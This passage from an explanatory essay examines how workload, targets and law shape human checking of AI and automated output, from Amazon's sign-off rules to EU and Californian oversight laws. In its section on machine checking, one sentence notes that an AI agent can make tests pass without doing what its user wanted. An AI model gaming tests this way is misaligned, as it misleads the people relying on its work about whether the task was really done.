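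The threat of a paused release may therefore matter more to managers than to individual engineers. A manager with a deadline would have a reason, which output targets don't provide, to give staff time to read the code. The same manager would also have a reason to put pressure on the auditors. No company has yet tried the scheme, and it tests understanding rather than correctness, so a team could explain its billing system well and still have overlooked refunds.

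### Pressure to produce more

Understanding code takes time, and employers may prefer that staff spend it on other work. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarises BBC interviews from 2026 with current and former staff at four AI companies. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks during major development pushes. A former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Employees said AI had not reduced the work expected of them, and that in many cases their employers asked for more.

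The interviews are about workload, not code review, and former employees may be more critical of a company. Still, the interviews suggest that salaried pay is less secure than it looks. An engineer whose next performance review depends on visible output also loses out by checking carefully, though later than a worker on a piece rate does.

One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted to paying less attention when rushed, even if the quality suffered. Interruptions may have a similar effect. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring work. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Other changes at work could have contributed.

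An employee who is short of time can also leave the checking to whoever receives the work. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a study at Microsoft, one product manager complained that colleagues had clearly used AI without revising the result, and that improving their contributions took a lot of labour. Suppose someone saves 20 minutes by not checking a document, and four colleagues then spend 15 minutes each working out what is wrong with it. The company loses a net 40 minutes, while the sender appears more productive. The complaint comes from one respondent, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

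### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In early March 2026, an outage of nearly six hours stopped many customers from buying anything on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology. Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

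Amazon disputes this. It said publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. However, Roytburg relays the Financial Times's finding that an early version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting.

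Amazon seems to have tightened review in other ways. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. This would be consistent with Amazon's claim that it set no new approval rule for AI users if it applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to make them. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for a separate incident at its cloud business involving its AI coding tool Kiro, but it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

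Whatever Amazon required, a senior engineer's sign-off can add a real check if that engineer knows something the junior one doesn't. A long-serving engineer might have known that the wiki's advice was out of date, but would have had to ask where the advice came from, which takes longer than approving a change that looks reasonable.

Suppose a senior engineer signs off on the work of six junior engineers, who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. Reviewing all 30 changes at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. With two hours a day for this work, the senior engineer can review six changes properly and approves the other 24 with almost no review. The junior engineers may also check less carefully because they rely on the senior engineer, as can happen whenever two people check the same work. Sign-off would then shift responsibility to the senior engineer and could reduce the total amount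 of checking.

*Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a local news site, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable because people become inconsistent when they have to give it repeatedly.

A rule for AI-assisted changes also relies on engineers to admit using AI, and those who want to avoid the review queue have a reason not to. Where AI writes most of the code, the rule covers nearly every change. Requiring two reviews only for the most critical systems, as in the reported reset, reduces both problems because reviewers have fewer changes to read and engineers don't have to declare how they wrote the code.

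In October 2026, Amazon also revised its guidelines for the software engineer's role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that outcomes matter most, not which tools an engineer uses. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. An engineer judged this way has less reason to use an agent just to be seen using one. The change may do less to encourage careful reading of the agent's work, since a missed error can take months to affect a customer.

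### Office staff who stay accountable

Product managers decide what a software team should build, and much of their work is writing documents. Ulloa and colleagues surveyed 885 of them at Microsoft between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. Those who discussed accountability generally thought they remained accountable for what the AI produced. One had delegated a newsletter to AI and said "it's now responsible but I am still accountable", because the newsletter still went out under the manager's name.

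Many employees responded to this accountability by choosing what to delegate. They were willing to hand over meeting summaries and formatting but hesitated over product specifications, where a mistake would do more harm. In terms of Huang and colleagues' model, they lowered the delegation probability $d$ instead of raising the verification effort $s$. This protects important documents without requiring anyone to check AI output well, but only if employees can refuse to use the tool. About a quarter of the managers who supervised others reported pressure from leadership to increase AI use, and one respondent said staff had "no choice" but to use it.

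Feeling accountable did not always lead to action. Among product managers who did not supervise others, 67% said they were aware of problems such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% said they regularly took steps to reduce them. Only 17% of those invited completed the survey, and respondents described their own behaviour at a company that sells AI tools.

Reviewers may also lose interest in checking even when they have autonomy and a reasonable workload. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and had considerable autonomy, but they disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections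 made any difference. The assistant changed only once in response to their feedback.

Eight tutors are too few to support a general rule, but the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found more errors after seeing how their work had turned out. Employers who give reviewers enough time may also need to show them what became of the errors they caught and missed.

### When machines do the checking

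Software can be as good or better when people read less of its code. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 errors. Reviewers who perform like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would remove 39 of them. If automated tests and AI reviewers removed 80, the software would have fewer errors even if nobody read the code. These detection rates won't hold everywhere, but careful human reading misses more errors than people might expect.

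Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used thousands of autonomous agents to write every line of its AWS Emulator, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). An emulator imitates an existing service, so engineers can in principle compare its behaviour with the original automatically. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse programs. AWS says the technique finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. Both accounts come from AWS's own engineers, and neither compares the results with what human reviewers would have found.

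Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding only if it is proven adequate. Human reviewers could not meet that standard either. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, a risk that also arises when raters use AI. An agent can also make tests pass without doing what its user wanted. In AI research, such a flaw can end up in a trained model, where it may be hard to detect and expensive to remove.

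People can still do useful work by deciding what the machines should check. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, reports that engineers on the Kiro team at AWS now put more effort into planning and design before the agents start. An engineer with 50 agents has less than ten minutes a day for each. That is too little time to read much code, but it may be enough to decide what a correct result looks like.

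One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to go further and review only the tests, without looking at the code. The developer thought this would work if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured what the product's designers wanted. In the billing task, someone who noticed that none of the tests included a refund could have found the error without reading the code.

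## Laws that protect the person doing the checking

Employers, clients and platforms set most of the terms that weaken checking, such as targets, task timers and penalties for disagreeing with the software. Most laws on human oversight do not regulate these terms. Like the American rules on insurance denials, they require a person to take part in a decision but let the employer decide how much time that person gets and what happens if they keep rejecting the software's output. A few newer laws also regulate the reviewer's job.

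### Protection for overriding the software

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who work this way at about 43 million. Software often assigns their tasks, sets their pay and blocks their accounts.

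Article 10 requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee this software effectively, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The people who oversee it must have the competence, training and authority the job needs, including authority to override automated decisions. The law protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions". A separate paragraph requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

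The protection from discipline addresses the kind of pressure naviHealth's coordinators described. If a platform told its reviewers to confirm 99% of the software's suspensions and warned anyone who confirmed fewer, it would be punishing them for overriding the software. In the worked example of Huang and colleagues' model, such a penalty could make the worker stop checking altogether. If the penalty were banned, the worker would again catch 58% of errors.

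Protecting overseers from every consequence would weaken oversight. If they also lost nothing by approving a wrong decision, the worker's stake in the same example would fall from 14 to 8, and the share of errors caught to 36%. The directive's wording may avoid this, because a court could decide that someone who approves decisions without reading them is not exercising the function of oversight.

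Article 10 gives weaker protection to a slow reviewer. If one reviewer phones each driver and finishes 20 cases a day while colleagues finish 60, a platform can discipline that reviewer and claim the reason was low output, not the overrides. The directive sets no minimum time per case and no daily maximum like the American limit on cervical smear slides. A regulator can at least enforce the requirement for "sufficient human resources". If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts a day and has five reviewers, each decision gets 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour day. Article 12 forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers, but this covers drivers and couriers, not the office staff who review decisions about them.

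Overseers may also find it hard to prove why they lost their jobs. When a driver presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. That rule does not cover overseers, who would have to rely on national employment law.

It is also unclear exactly whom Article 10 protects. Under Article 11, a worker can discuss a decision with a contact person at the platform and ask for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. Like the overseers in Article 10, contact persons need competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't protect them from dismissal. For that protection, they would have to show that they also count as overseers under Article 10.

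The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protected one kind of internal critic in a similar way. Under it, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing that job. The directive also uses the GDPR's upper limit for fines, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Four countries met the deadline

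EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, citing the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

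The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, reports that the German chamber representing the states had passed a resolution in September asking the federal government for a bill. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late.

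The delay matters to reviewers because a directive binds governments, and people generally cannot enforce it against a private employer until it is written into national law. If a German platform dismissed a reviewer this month for overriding the software, the reviewer could not rely on Article 10 alone.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act covers many more workplaces and applies without national laws to carry it out. Its oversight rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, managing and dismissing staff, deciding who gets public benefits, and pricing health insurance. They generally do not cover coding agents or freelancers' writing tools.

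Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

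Being aware of automation bias probably does little by itself, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

Neither article mentions workload, time per case or targets, and neither protects an overseer from dismissal. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time, but an employer could claim that a manual and a help desk meet the requirement.

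The act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate verification makes it harder for the second person to rely on the first, as the signers of the Butler Snow motion may have done.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but after changes to the act that year, the start date for software that manages workers is December 2027, according to *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). Some automated scoring may fall outside the act, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Poland's old job-centre questionnaire, for example, added up points under rules that officials had written.

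### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Companies sometimes have a legal reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated processing, but the restriction does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved. The researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which the person is only a rubber stamp (SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026).

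On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's human reviewers had more than a symbolic role in closing four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, the team had to examine other facts as well as the software's information. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The law firm De Clercq reported that a lower court had accepted this account in 2021, including Uber's statement that both employees had to agree.

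The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers had influenced the decisions. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain what influence the reviewers had, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers) and treated the three decisions as solely automated.

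The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling (Metikoš, 2023), European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's reviewers may have had both. The court found only that Uber had failed to show that they did more than approve everything unread. Requiring the company to show this helps outsiders, because the company holds the records and a driver cannot find out what the reviewers in Kraków did.

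A company could try to satisfy such a court with figures on how often its reviewers overrule the software. Those figures alone would be weak evidence, because they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. A conversation with the driver is better evidence because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacked. But a company could stage the conversation by holding a two-minute call that never affects the outcome.

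A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. The finding did not cover permanent closures for fraud, the kind that the Kraków team reviewed. Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report republished by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records.

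The three sets of EU rules differ most in how they treat the reviewer's time and job security.

| Rules | Competence | Time | Authority | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Competence and training | "Sufficient human resources" | Power to override | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias | No explicit rule | Power to disregard or reverse output | None |
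| Authorities' test under GDPR Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | No explicit rule | Power to change the decision | None |

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates the evidence a reviewer must find. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles reports that employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated decision system, meaning software that produces a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation.

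If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the output before the employer acts on it. CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm, says this could involve reviewing managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and peer reviews, and interviewing witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. On paper, this gives the reviewer considerable authority.

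However, the reviewer may also corroborate the output using the data that produced it. If a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because their scanner was idle for 90 minutes, a reviewer can confirm the calculation by finding 90 idle minutes in the scanner log. The log won't show whether the scanner was broken or the worker was helping an injured colleague. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required an independent investigation whenever a system's output helped an employer decide, which would have made it harder for reviewers to check only the log.

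Amazon's experience shows why the power to override an automated decision is not enough. Amazon's lawyer wrote in a 2018 letter about a Baltimore warehouse that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. According to SmarterArticles, the warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year, out of a workforce of about 2,500. We don't know how often supervisors looked into a case or what they found, so we can't tell how many of those dismissals a real check would have prevented.

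SB 947 requires corroboration but does not set how many cases a reviewer handles in a day. The penalty for skipping the work is at most $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. If interviewing witnesses takes a reviewer three hours at $60 an hour, the review costs $180. An employer who cared only about the penalty would then do the review only if the chance of being caught were above 36%. A wrongful dismissal can bring other costs, such as a lawsuit under older employment laws, and these costs give employers a stronger reason to check.

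### Challenging a score at work

Britain has no law specifically on AI, so whether anyone can correct an automated assessment depends largely on the workplace. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025, and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In the survey, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of each call. The union representatives said that sentiment scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

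In some call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others this was difficult. In their interviews, Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about the software were less negative where agents could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct them. They did not measure whether the corrected scores were more accurate, and they found that many managers had a limited understanding of how the software worked.

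Still, a right to challenge scores could make a manager's checking more productive. Suppose the software scores 1,000 calls a day, gets 5% of them wrong, and leaves the manager time to replay 20. A random sample of 20 would contain one wrong score on average. If the agents who took the calls picked the 20 and were right about half of them, the manager would find ten. Agents can help because they know what happened on the call and have money at stake. But they have no reason to report scores that are too high, so those errors would remain.

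Unions can also negotiate such rights before an employer introduces the software, if they hear about it in time. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change such systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The AI Act allows collective agreements that protect workers better than it does.

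The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios gave writers control at an earlier stage. A studio could not require writers to use AI, so they could avoid delegating work to it. The studio also had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated, so they knew when a draft needed checking for AI errors. Freelancers' clients often don't have that information. Neither rule gave writers the final decision on what the studio did with a script.

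A collective agreement could set terms that the laws leave open, such as a maximum number of cases per shift or a promise that overrides will not count against reviewers in performance reviews. If the employer broke those terms, the union could act on a reviewer's behalf, so the reviewer would not have to challenge the employer alone.

### Cost and delay

Employers object that these rules add work to decisions that are often simple. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at the employment firm Ogletree Deakins, told the Guardian that it was unrealistic to make employers jump through "10 hoops" for each tool, SmarterArticles reports. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2025 because it would have required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice. SB 947 dropped the duty to tell workers about a system in advance, so they now hear about it only after an employer has used it against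 them.

Unclear wording also adds legal costs. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers, noted in a guide to California's No Robo Bosses legislation that there is no clear guidance on the difference between relying "solely" and relying "primarily" on software. The line between relying on software "primarily" and relying on it less may matter more to workers. A manager who glances at a score and then writes a paragraph could claim that the software was only one factor, and the employer would then not have to corroborate anything.

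To give each suspension a real review of 15 minutes, the platform with 1,000 suspensions a day would need about 31 reviewers instead of five. Because the directive requires a human decision even for a suspension, the platform would also face a delay whenever suspicious accounts waited in a queue. If someone has taken over a driver's account, passengers may be at risk until a reviewer acts.

This objection is strongest for short suspensions that a platform can quickly reverse. It is much weaker for permanent closures, where a day's delay usually does the platform little harm and a mistake can take away a driver's livelihood. Mistakes may also be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own reports from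 one state, but they suggest that skipping the review saves platforms money at drivers' expense.

### Whether the rules change checking

No one can yet compare checking before and after the newest laws. SB 947 and the AI Act's oversight duties have not taken effect, and most EU countries have not yet written the Platform Work Directive into national law.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the Uber cases suggest that it can change what companies do, though slowly. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the violations. This is evidence that enforcement can end fully automated decisions, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviews a case now.

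The directive has had an uneven start, so a platform that operates in both Italy and Germany now has reviewers covered by a national law in one country but not the other. Researchers could compare how often reviewers in each country correct wrong suspensions, which they could identify by planting errors or by finding drivers who were later cleared of wrongdoing. The comparison would fail if the platform used one team and one set of rules for the whole EU, and Uber's team in Kraków suggests that it might.
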